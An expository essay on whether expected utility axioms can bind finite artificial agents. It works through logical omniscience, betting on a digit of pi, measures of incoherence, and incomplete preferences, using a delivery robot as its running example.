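# Expected Utility Axioms for Bounded Artificial Agents: Norm or Idealization?

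## What the axioms demand and why no finite machine meets them

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the largest total. Economists use the theory to model investors, and computer scientists use it to build planning machines. Much of the case for it rests on a short list of conditions on preference, called the expected utility axioms, and on a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

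The idea of utility is older than the axioms. Mathematicians of the early eighteenth century mostly assumed that a prudent person maximizes expected money. Daniel Bernoulli disagreed, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published 1954) retells one of his examples. A pauper comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the pauper would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, even though its expected value is 10,000. He proposed that people maximize the expectation of what money is worth to them, which grows more slowly than the amount of money. Savage found this "worth" mystical because Bernoulli did not explain where it came from. The axioms provide an explanation by deriving utilities from preferences between options.

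The axioms assume an agent that can compare any two options and reason without limit, but a machine has a fixed memory and usually a deadline. For example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel might have one second to choose a route at a junction. The parcel may arrive on time, late or damaged, and the robot prefers these outcomes in that order.

### The two theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility theory its modern form in the 1940s. In their version, an agent chooses among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The bridge route, whose cobbles shake the parcel, might be the lottery (0.9 on time, 0.1 damaged), and the ring road might be the lottery (late for certain). Preferences over lotteries should satisfy four conditions.

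1. *Completeness.* For any lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or Y to X. The robot has to prefer the bridge, prefer the ring road, or be indifferent. It may not have a preferential gap, in which it prefers neither route and a slight improvement to one of them would still not settle the matter.
2. *Transitivity.* If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z. A robot that ranks the bridge above the ring road, and the ring road above an alley with a 0.3 chance of damage, ranks the bridge above the alley.
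3. *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a p chance of X (otherwise Z) to a p chance of Y (otherwise Z), for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the depot tosses a coin and calls the robot home on tails. A robot that prefers the bridge to the ring road must still prefer "bridge if heads" to "ring road if heads".
4. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse. A small enough risk of damage is worth running for the sake of punctuality, and a large enough one is not. The robot cannot treat damage as infinitely bad.

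By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if the expected value of u is at least as great under X as under Y. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The robot's choices determine its values. If u(on time) = 1 and u(damaged) = 0, then u(late) is the probability of being on time in the lottery between those two outcomes that the robot finds exactly as good as being late. If that lottery is (0.8 on time, 0.2 damaged), then u(late) = 0.8. The bridge scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and beats the ring road; if the risk of damage were 0.25, it would score 0.75 and lose. The theorem does not imply that the robot stores u or computes with it.

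Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as data. That suits a casino. At a horse race, or at a junction in traffic, nobody hands out the odds, and Savage's achievement was to derive probabilities from preferences as well. His setting has three ingredients. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. An *outcome* (he wrote "consequence") is anything that may happen to the agent. An *act* is a function that attaches an outcome to every state. Savage illustrated them with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, doubtful one, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The robot's problem has the same shape:

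| Act | Bridge open | Bridge raised |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | on time | very late |
| Take the ring road | late | late |
| Query the bridge camera, then choose | barely on time | late, and a little more |

Savage's first postulate requires preferences over acts to be complete and transitive. His second formalizes what he called the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican would win the election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat would, he should buy it without waiting for the result. This postulate plays the same role for acts that independence plays for lotteries. The remaining five are more technical. Among other things, they prevent the value of an outcome from depending on the state in which it occurs, and they require that the states can be divided into events as improbable as one likes.

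Savage then derives probabilities from bets. If the robot can choose between winning a prize if the bridge is open and winning the same prize if it rains, the event it bets on counts as the more probable for it. Ten coin tosses can turn such comparisons into numbers. If the robot treats the 1,024 possible sequences as equally likely, comparing "the bridge is open" with larger and larger sets of sequences determines its probability to within 1/1,024, and more tosses narrow it further. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his postulates ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit (he added some technical care for acts with infinitely many outcomes).

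### Where a finite machine falls short

A finite machine cannot satisfy the axioms if they are read literally, because there is a lottery between "on time" and "damaged" for every real number between 0 and 1, and a finite memory can distinguish only finitely many of them. Savage recognized a similar problem for people. His postulates imply that he can determine his probability that the next president will be a Democrat to any degree of accuracy, but he could determine it only roughly. Few people would worry if rounding were the only problem, but two other demands raise more serious difficulties.

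One demand is that the robot rank every pair of options. Savage's acts are arbitrary functions from states to outcomes, so the ranking has to cover every assignment of outcomes to states, including those that no route on the map could bring about. If twenty stretches of street matter and each is either open or blocked, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states. With three outcomes, the number of acts is 3 raised to the power 1,048,576, which has about half a million digits. The robot need not store the whole ranking, because a short rule can rank all the pairs implicitly. For example, a rule could compare acts only by what they yield when every street is open. That ranking is complete and transitive, but useless for delivering parcels. It is much harder to produce a complete ranking that also reflects the robot's purpose and everything it has learned.

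Savage considered letting some acts be incomparable to express the feeling of indecision, but conjectured that this approach would lead nowhere. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) drop the completeness axiom and note that the set of acts may contain many that the agent will never consider. They represent the agent with a set of probabilities and utilities instead of one probability and one utility function.

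The other demand is on belief. A probability function gives every logical truth probability 1, gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, and never gives a statement a higher probability than anything it entails. An agent with such a function is logically omniscient, meaning it is certain of every logical truth and of every consequence of what it is certain of. Savage conceded in a footnote that a person of the kind he describes cannot be uncertain about any decidable question of mathematics, and gave the digits of pi as an example. The robot's map and list of addresses together entail which order of deliveries is shortest, so if the robot is certain of the map and the list, it must also be certain of the shortest order, and within the second.

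No computer can be logically omniscient over a language as rich as first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), even with unlimited time. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no Turing machine can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols, one square at a time, on an endless tape. It can compute whatever an ordinary computer can, so the result applies to ordinary computers as well.

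A machine with limited time can compute much less. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for a problem description of length n, its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a problem is tractable, because an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ steps takes twice as many with each symbol added to the description.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem whose solutions one can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists, though most specialists expect that none does. Finding the shortest round trip through n addresses is NP-hard. A classic exact method takes about n²2ⁿ steps. At a billion steps a second, it would take under half a second for 20 addresses, about 20 days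 for 40, and more than 100,000 years for 60. These are worst-case bounds, and good software solves many large instances quickly, but the robot has no guarantee that today's list is one of them.

Ordinary reasoning under uncertainty faces the same barrier. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz (2013) discusses belief networks, diagrams whose arrows show which propositions bear directly on the probability of which others. In the robot's network, rain might slow traffic on both the bridge and the ring road, and either delay might make the parcel late, so two paths link rain to lateness. Computing exact probabilities in networks with such multiple paths is NP-hard in the worst case. Horvitz mentions that problems in medicine often call for such networks.

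### Savage's small worlds

Savage did not think people could apply his theory to every decision. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Carried to its logical extreme, the first requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail and against every possible state of the world, and to choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task does not remotely resemble anything a human being can do. He thought that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way was beyond us.

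Savage assumed that thinking takes no time or effort, though he said this was far from true in complicated situations. One could instead treat calculation as an act and ask whether it is worth performing. Savage suspected that formalizing this would lead to a regress, since deciding how long to think also takes thought.

Savage therefore confined the theory to *small worlds*, which are simplified decision problems that leave out most distinctions between states, so that one really can consider all the possibilities before choosing. The robot's two-column table is a small world. Savage admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing one and left the choice to judgment and experience. Horvitz, writing as an engineer, similarly complains that the axioms give no guidance on what to represent or in how much detail. Blume and colleagues observe that real choices do not come with a list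 of states, so they start from simple programs of the form "if the test holds, do this, otherwise do that" and derive the states from the agent's preferences among them.

A small world can also mislead while satisfying every postulate. What counts as an outcome there is really an act in the larger world, with an uncertain value of its own. Let g and h be two such outcomes, h the better, and let P be the agent's probability in the larger world. Savage showed that the small-world choices reveal not P(B) for an event B but

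Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E is the expected value. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the bridge is open or closed, and the prize in its bets is a spare battery charge. The charge is worth 3 units if the bridge is closed, since the detour is long, and 1 unit if it is open. The robot will rather bet on "closed", and its bets will reveal a probability of 1.5/2, or 0.75, where its actual opinion is 0.5. Savage felt that the danger of being taken in this way was remote, but he had no workable test for it that did not bring the larger world back in.

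The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, holds that Savage's later followers dropped this restriction without noticing what it was for. He compares them to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth because it works in a field. On his reading, the agent first imagines every piece of evidence it might receive, checks whether its gut judgments about all those cases cohere, and revises them until they do. The axioms describe the agent only once it has completed this process, which it can do only in a small world. Others would answer that a theory may be correct about what rationality requires even where nobody can comply. The strength of that reply depends on what sort of thing one takes the axioms to be.

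### What the axioms could be for such a machine

The axioms could be a *requirement*, so that any violation is a fault in the agent. Savage leaned toward this reading for his own decisions. He used his postulates "to police my own decisions for consistency", and when he caught himself with a cycle of preferences, he felt much the same discomfort as he did at a logical contradiction. Arguments for this reading often claim that an agent that violates the axioms can be exploited. A sure loss, or Dutch book, is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose in every possible state. A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it began with. Binmore objects that the Dutch book argument assumes someone who is always ready to take one side or the other of any bet, and he wonders whether any financier ever felt bound to do so.

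The axioms could also be a *standard of evaluation*, which measures how good a choice or a state of mind is, whether or not the agent could have done better. A marathon time measures a runner's performance without implying that everyone who misses the record has done something wrong. Or the axioms could be an *idealization*, a false simplification that is useful for prediction, explanation or design, like the frictionless plane in mechanics. Savage also allowed for this reading. He thought his postulates were crude and shallow as psychology but practical in suitably limited domains. Binmore is happy to keep the theory as a modelling tool.

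The verdict on the same event depends on how the axioms are read. Suppose the robot has one second to decide and takes the ring road, but an hour's calculation from its own probabilities and utilities would have favoured the bridge. If the axioms are requirements, the robot is at fault. If they are a standard, its choice fell short by a measurable amount, and whether to fault the robot is a separate question. If they are an idealization, a model of the robot has made one wrong prediction, and the model should be judged by how often it does so and whether a better one is available.

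Whether to write the axioms into the robot's specification is a separate question for its builder. Horvitz approaches it by dividing the value of a computation into what it adds to the decision and what is lost through delay. He points out that under time pressure a rough method can have the higher expected value. Suppose the best route is worth 0.90, a quick guess is worth 0.85, and each second of waiting subtracts 0.01. Ten seconds of exact calculation then leave 0.80, while one second of guessing leaves 0.84. On these figures, a builder could accept the axioms as a norm for every rational agent and still ship the robot that guesses. A builder who thinks the axioms bind nobody could also build them in, perhaps because a machine that obeys them is easier to predict.

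## A bet on a remote digit of pi: can logical omniscience bind a finite reasoner?

Savage returned to the cost of thinking in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Suppose someone has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking," or whether that would "entail paradox." The philosopher Ian Hacking opened his reply with this question and remarked that it is entirely general. It concerns everything that follows from what a person knows, so it applies to the delivery robot's shortest round as well as to pi.

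### A sure loss that takes work to find

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) uses the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi. Every known method of computing it needs at least about 10¹⁰⁰ steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone who has not computed the digit will naturally think odd and even equally likely.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to the digit being odd, and will buy or sell for 0.50 a ticket that pays 1 if it is odd. If the digit is even, a bettor can sell the robot the ticket, and the robot loses 0.50. If the digit is odd, the bettor can buy the ticket from the robot, which takes in 0.50 and pays out 1. The digit is the same in every logically possible state of the world, so the right trade costs the robot 0.50 in all of them, which is a sure loss by the textbook definition. But the bettor can only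 find out which trade to offer by computing the digit. A bettor who has not computed it is as likely to lose 0.50 as to win it.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) derive the same problem from the laws of probability. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement is never more probable than what it implies, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. They note that the bookie in the classical argument needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not.

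A robot might instead assign probability 0.6 to "odd" and 0.6 to "even". Someone who knows nothing about pi can sell it both tickets for a total of 1.20 and pay out exactly 1. By the textbook standard, this robot and the one that assigns 0.5 to each are both incoherent, although the first has made an accounting error and the second just hasn't done an enormous calculation. Much of the later work tries to distinguish the two cases.

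### Why no program is certain of every theorem

A machine with enough time and memory could compute any particular digit of pi. But a diagonal argument shows that, if arithmetic is consistent, no machine can achieve coherence over the whole of arithmetic, even with unlimited time. The theorem of Church and Turing does not quite establish this, because it rules out only a program that separates logical truths from all other sentences. A coherent probability function must give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes, but it has some freedom over the sentences that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, and a program might exploit that freedom.

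1. Suppose there is a program P that takes any sentence of arithmetic, always halts, and returns a probability: 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence.
2. For any program e, let S(e) be the arithmetical sentence "e, run on its own text, halts with output 1". If e does halt with output 1, there is a finite record of the run, and one can check the record line by line within arithmetic, so S(e) is a theorem. If e halts with output 0, the record proves that the output is 0, so arithmetic refutes S(e).
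3. Build a new program D out of P. Given the text of a program e, D gets from P the probability of S(e). D outputs 0 if that probability is at least ½, and 1 if it is lower. Since P always halts, so does D.
4. Run D on its own text. If D outputs 1, then S(D) is a theorem, P gives it probability 1, and D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, then arithmetic refutes S(D), P gives it probability 0, and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P does not exist.

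Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences *recursively inseparable*, meaning that no program answers "yes" to all of the former and "no" to all of the latter, however it answers the rest. The argument depends only on which side of ½ P's probabilities fall, so it also rules out a program that only assigns more than ½ to every theorem and less than ½ to every refutable sentence. A program can still revise its probabilities forever and converge to the correct values in the limit, as the learners that Garrabrant and colleagues construct do.

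### Coherence relative to what the reasoner has worked out

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Hacking proposed to count a state as possible for a person unless the person knows that it does not obtain. Until the robot has done the calculation, "odd" and "even" are both possible for it. If it assigns each a probability of 0.5, it gains in one state what it loses in the other, so nobody can guarantee it a loss. The robot that assigns 0.6 to each still loses in both. Since one of the two states is logically impossible, Hacking's proposal requires admitting *impossible states*.

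For this to work, knowing something must not automatically mean knowing its consequences. A person may know p, know that p implies q, and still not know q, because they have never considered the two together. That is realistic, but it lets a reasoner stay coherent by failing to draw inferences. A robot that has never noticed that a digit cannot be both odd and even can price the two tickets at 0.6 each and still count as coherent.

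Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) reaches the same issue by way of an objection from the philosopher of science Clark Glymour. In 1915, Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. In Bayesian terms, evidence e supports hypothesis h if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). But if everyone already knows e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h | e) equals P(h), so e can't support any hypothesis.

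Garber answers that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory entails the drift. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen that at once and could not have discovered it later. If Garber is right, the axioms' idealization of reasoners as logically omniscient damages even the study of how people learn from observation, where Bayesians had usually accepted it as a harmless simplification.

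His remedy is to give up on a universal "scientific robot" whose language can express everything, and to think of Bayesian theory as a hand-held calculator for one problem at a time. The user enters only the sentences the problem needs, and the calculator treats each of them as an unanalysed unit, including the sentence "h entails e". The possible states are then simply all the ways of assigning true and false to the units. To give "entails" some of its meaning, Garber adds one condition:

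P(e | h, and h entails e) = 1.

The three units h, e and "h entails e" give eight possible states, and the condition assigns probability 0 to the one in which h is true, h entails e, and e is false. Garber proved that even with infinitely many sentences, this condition lets the reasoner be uncertain about every entailment at once, except the claim that a tautology entails a contradiction, which gets probability 0.

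Suppose that e is old news, so that P(e) = 1 and four states remain. A physicist might begin with these probabilities:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| h false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The probability of h starts at 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. When the physicist finds the derivation, the right-hand column is ruled out and the probability of h rises to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Garber compares this with an alternative that treats coherence only as a goal. Under that alternative, a physicist who proves that h entails e sets P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts other probabilities as coherence requires. When e is old evidence, P(e | h) is already 1, so the discovery would change nothing.

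The calculator is too permissive. Garber's condition also allows numbers in the table that would have made the discovery count *against* h. If "the digit is odd" is a unit, 0.5 and 0.99 are both coherent probabilities for it. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar complaint about proposals that relax the probability laws until someone has found a proof, because these proposals leave open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with finding flaws in Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

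Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, keeps more of the logic. He too defines probabilities over a small set of sentences, but he requires them to respect every implication the reasoner can establish with its available resources. As the reasoner works longer, it adds sentences to the set and finds new implications, so the probabilities have to change. This allows less freedom than Garber's calculator does, but it makes coherence depend on the reasoner's resources as well as its beliefs, so two robots with the same evidence but different processors can have different obligations.

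### Ought and can

Others would keep the norm as it is. The obvious objection is that "ought" implies "can", so a finite robot, which cannot be logically omniscient, has no obligation to be.

In one sense, the robot can easily be certain of the truth about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit, because one of the programs "print *odd*" and "print *even*" is correct and both are trivial to run. MacFie concludes that one cannot sensibly judge an answer to a single mathematical question by how good an output it is, since the best output is the truth. One has to judge a method over a whole class of questions. The robot lacks a method that reliably finds the digit before the bet closes, and the inseparability argument shows that no machine has such a method for arithmetic as a whole. The objection therefore seems to succeed against the claim that coherence is a requirement, since it would be odd to fault a robot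 for lacking a program that cannot exist.

David Christensen and Lyle Zynda, who both defend coherence as an ideal, do not need that claim, because they treat coherence as a standard of evaluation. We already judge proofs this way, since a proof with a gap is invalid even if nobody alive could have spotted the gap.

The reply still requires an explanation of why, among the many scales on which a robot falls short of perfection, this one measures *rationality*. Garber thinks it should be no more irrational to fail to know the least prime number above one million (1,000,003) than to fail to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. A defender of the ideal can answer that the robot's existing knowledge entails the prime but not the number of volumes. That is true, but the robot has to spend time in either case, and asking the library may well be quicker than computing a remote digit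 of pi. If certainty about the digit is better because it is more accurate, certainty about the number of volumes is better for the same reason, so logic no longer has a special standing.

An unreachable ideal of rationality can tell us about imperfect thinkers only if we can say what being closer to it means and why closer is better. This is the central problem of the philosopher Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). She argues that less irrational degrees of belief are generally more accurate and better guides to action, and that measures of distance from the ideal can make this precise.

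### Degrees of incoherence

One such measure is the largest loss that a bettor can guarantee, divided by the total stake. Without the division, a bettor could make any incoherence look worse by betting more. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to A, "the bridge is open", and 0.6 to not-A. A bettor sells it a ticket on each that pays 1 if the claim is true. The robot pays 1.20 and gets 1 back, a loss of 0.20. The total stake is 2, so the guaranteed loss is 0.1 per unit. If the robot had assigned 0.55 to each, the guaranteed loss would have been 0.05 per unit.

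This figure also measures how far the robot's probabilities are from coherence. The nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which changes each number by 0.1. In general, the guaranteed loss per unit of stake equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. Engineers can also use this kind of measure as a penalty when training a model.

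The measure gives a strange verdict on pi if one applies it literally. For a robot that says fifty-fifty about the digit, a bettor who knows the answer can guarantee a loss of 0.5 per unit, five times the figure for the blunder about the bridge. The result changes if one counts only the states that the robot has not ruled out, as Hacking suggested:

| The robot's probabilities | Guaranteed loss, all logically possible states | Guaranteed loss, states the robot has not ruled out |
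|---|---|---|
| bridge open 0.6, closed 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| digit odd 0.5, even 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| digit odd 0.6, even 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column is much more useful to an engineer because it shows which errors an opponent with no more computing power than the robot could exploit. It also makes the score depend on what the robot has worked out, so a machine that thinks less can score better.

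### Does a step toward coherence help?

Accuracy gives a reason to reduce incoherence that doesn't depend on bookies. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth values, which are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. If the robot assigns 0.6 to "open" and 0.6 to "closed", it scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever is true. At (0.55, 0.55) it scores 0.505, and at (0.5, 0.5) it scores 0.50. Each step makes the robot more accurate whether "open" or "closed" is true, and also reduces its guaranteed betting loss.

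Other ways of becoming coherent do not guarantee a better score. If the robot moves from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4), it becomes fully coherent, but its score is 0.32 if the bridge is open and 0.72, much worse than before, if the bridge is closed.

Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some way of approaching coherence increases accuracy in every possible state and also reduces the guaranteed loss. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts the result but thinks the strategy needs a small adjustment. His version uses the kind of scoring rule that measures accuracy to measure how well probabilities guide action. He argues that if the two rules are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence improves both accuracy and guidance.

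When a reasoner breaks several rules of probability, correcting one violation can increase its guaranteed loss. Economists call the similar problem in markets the problem of the second best: when a market cannot meet every condition for an optimum, meeting one more can make things worse. Suppose the robot's probabilities for its parcel are 0.5 for on time, 0.4 for late, 0.4 for damaged, and 0.6 for "late or damaged", where exactly one of the three outcomes will occur. These break two rules: "late or damaged" should equal 0.4 + 0.4, and "on time" and "late or damaged" should add up to 1. A bettor does best by selling the robot tickets on the three separate outcomes for a total of 1.30. Only one ticket will pay out, and it pays 1, so the robot loses 0.30 on a stake of 3, or 0.10 per unit. If the robot repairs the first rule by raising "late or damaged" to 0.8, the bettor can sell it tickets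 on "on time" and "late or damaged" for 1.30. The robot then loses 0.30 on a stake of only 2, or 0.15 per unit.

So "satisfy as many of the laws as you can" is bad advice. The robot has to move all its probabilities together in the right direction, which can be hard to find. Even checking whether a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can coherently be given probability 1 requires checking whether the formula can be true, which is NP-hard.

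Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, points out that an incoherent agent who updates by Bayes' rule can end up less coherent than before, depending on which data arrive. Suppose the robot gives 0.9 to "open" and 0.6 to "closed", and updates each probability separately by multiplying its odds. A sensor reading that is twice as likely if the bridge is closed changes the pair to about 0.82 and 0.75, and the guaranteed loss rises from 0.25 per unit to about 0.28. A reading that is twice as likely if the bridge is open gives about 0.95 and 0.43, and the loss falls to about 0.19. Two robots could therefore begin alike and follow the same rule, yet one could end up more coherent only because its sensor gave a different reading. Babic concludes that comparisons of rationality between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. This is a serious problem if degrees of coherence are supposed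 to be used to grade the agent, but less serious if they are used to grade only the agent's current beliefs, since nobody expects those to be free of luck.

The digit of pi is harder for the theory of approximation than any of these cases. If the robot's credence in "odd" is 0.5, its squared error is 0.25. Moving to 0.6 reduces the error to 0.16 if the digit is odd and increases it to 0.36 if the digit is even. Since the digit is the same in every logically possible state, either this step up or an equal step down is certain to improve the robot's accuracy, as De Bona and Staffel's theorem implies. But the robot cannot tell which without computing the digit, so knowing that an improvement exists gives it no reason to leave 0.5. Whether it should look for the improvement depends on how much effort the calculation would take. Savage wanted the theory to allow for that effort, but neither the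 guaranteed loss nor the Brier score includes it.

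## An agent that cannot rank two options: can completeness bind?

A robot that is undecided about a digit of pi could settle the question with enough computing steps, but some comparisons may have no answer for a calculation to find. Suppose the depot gives the delivery robot two aims, getting parcels to the hospital and getting parcels to the school, and never tells it how many of one are worth one of the other. Each plan for the afternoon then has two scores, the number of hospital parcels and the number of school parcels:

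A = (10, 0), A-minus = (9, 0), B = (0, 10).

The robot prefers A to A-minus, which is worse for the hospital and no better for the school, but it ranks neither against B. It therefore violates completeness, even though it knows every score exactly.

### Utility without a complete ranking

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that other axioms also misdescribe real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a norm. Some lotteries are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and others are too complex to judge by intuition. He also imagined someone who prefers cocoa to a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, reverses that preference when the odds are swapped, and will not say at what odds it switches. Aumann doubted that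 rationality requires a decision in such cases.

Aumann showed that much of utility theory survives without the completeness axiom. There is still a function u such that u(x) is greater than u(y) whenever the agent prefers x to y, but a higher value of u does not always mean that the agent prefers that option. For the robot, one such function adds the two scores, which gives A, A-minus and B the values 10, 9 and 10. Another counts school parcels double, which gives 10, 9 and 20. Both rank A above A-minus, as the robot does, but neither shows that the robot cannot rank A and B. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, as two do for the robot, or if the continuity axiom is strengthened.

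Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves conceded that a person might not always be able to decide between two options. They suggested that a theory without completeness would need a utility with many dimensions, but did not develop one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, did so, after a 2002 draft that they signed "Manolo". They replace the single utility function with a set U of them. The agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when

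E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. A transitive preference has such a representation if and only if it satisfies independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. (The proof assumes that the space of outcomes is compact, a technical condition that any finite list meets.) If U contains only one function, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem again.

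The robot's U can be the pair of scores. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (5, 5), so the robot prefers it to a sure (4, 4) and prefers a sure (6, 6) to it, but does not rank it against a sure (7, 4). The robot still multiplies scores by probabilities and adds them, but it does not reduce the two totals to one. To complete its ranking, it would have to give hospital parcels some weight w and school parcels 1 − w. A then beats B if w is above 1/2, and A-minus beats B if w is above 10/19, or about 0.53. The axioms require the robot to have some such weight but do not determine which.

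### Why a forced choice does not reveal a ranking

The robot has to go somewhere, but its choice need not reveal what it prefers. If it heads for the school, an observer cannot tell whether it preferred B, was indifferent and tossed a coin, or had no ranking and tossed a coin. The small-improvement test separates the last two cases. If the robot were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to anything worse than A, including A-minus. It does not prefer B to A-minus, so it was not indifferent.

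This test can miss the gap if the robot has a fixed habit. Suppose the robot always goes to the school when it has no ranking. It then picks B over A, B over A-minus and A over A-minus, just as a robot with the complete ranking B, A, A-minus would. The robot satisfies completeness if a preference is only a pattern of choice, but not if a preference is something the robot computes with, because its ranking still has a gap and the habit is only a rule for breaking deadlocks.

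The test also does not distinguish a gap in the robot's values from an unfinished calculation. Suppose the robot must choose between two rounds of 60 hospital addresses and has not worked out which is shorter. Taking a second off one round may not settle the choice, but more computing would. The robot could also assign probabilities to the possible lengths, as it did to the digit of pi, and rank the rounds by expected length. Neither remedy works for A and B, because the robot already knows their scores. It has no unknown quantity to assign probabilities to, unless the depot intended an exchange rate and did not state it.

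Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, call a strict preference computable if a single program can eventually confirm that one bundle of goods is better than another whenever that is true. They proved that a preference is computable in this sense exactly when a computable utility function represents it. Even then, there may be no program that finds the best bundle, but they proved that a computable best choice exists if a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both.

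These results do not show that a computable agent must have complete preferences, because Richter and Wong assume that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. The robot breaks this condition, since A is not better than B and B is not better than A-minus, but A is better than A-minus. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* proves a similar result for lotteries and also assumes that the agent can compare all of them. Incomparable lotteries do appear in constructive versions of the theory, such as *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (2023).

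Richter and Wong also point out that indifference is generally not computable, even for an agent whose preferences are complete. Two utilities that agree to a million decimal places may differ at the next, so a program that calculates them digit by digit can refute a tie but never confirm one. A gap in preferences like the robot's is easier to establish, because rough estimates are enough to show that A is better for the hospital and B is better for the school. The preference for A over A-minus could be harder to establish, because it depends on an exact tie for the school, but this problem doesn't arise if the scores are whole numbers.

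So the robot's gap does not show that it has computed too little. Unlike in the case of the digit of pi, the robot could also close the gap at once, by adopting any weight. A defender of completeness has to show what is wrong with leaving it open.

### The money pump and a rule against it

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this purpose, and Johan Gustafsson later discussed it in a book on such arguments. The robot starts with A on its schedule. A trader offers to swap A for B, and since the robot does not prefer A, it may accept. The trader then offers to swap B for A-minus, which the robot may also accept. It ends up with nine hospital parcels when it could have kept ten. This can happen even if it knew about both offers from the start. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it cannot rank two options, it makes both swaps a quarter of the time.

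The argument is weak because it shows only that the robot may make both swaps. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X keeps trading in a circle because it prefers each swap. The robot does not prefer either of its swaps, so it could refuse one of them without acting against any preference.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley turns this into a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Once the robot has given up A, it refuses A-minus and keeps B. Sami Petersen has worked out formally how agents with preference gaps can avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

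The policy makes the robot's choices depend on its past, which one might object to. A robot that began the day with B is allowed to swap it for A-minus, while one that gave up A to get B is not, although both face the same choice with the same consequences. That would be odd if their preferences determined the choice, but they don't. The choice therefore needs another basis, and avoiding a sure waste of a parcel seems a better one than a coin toss.

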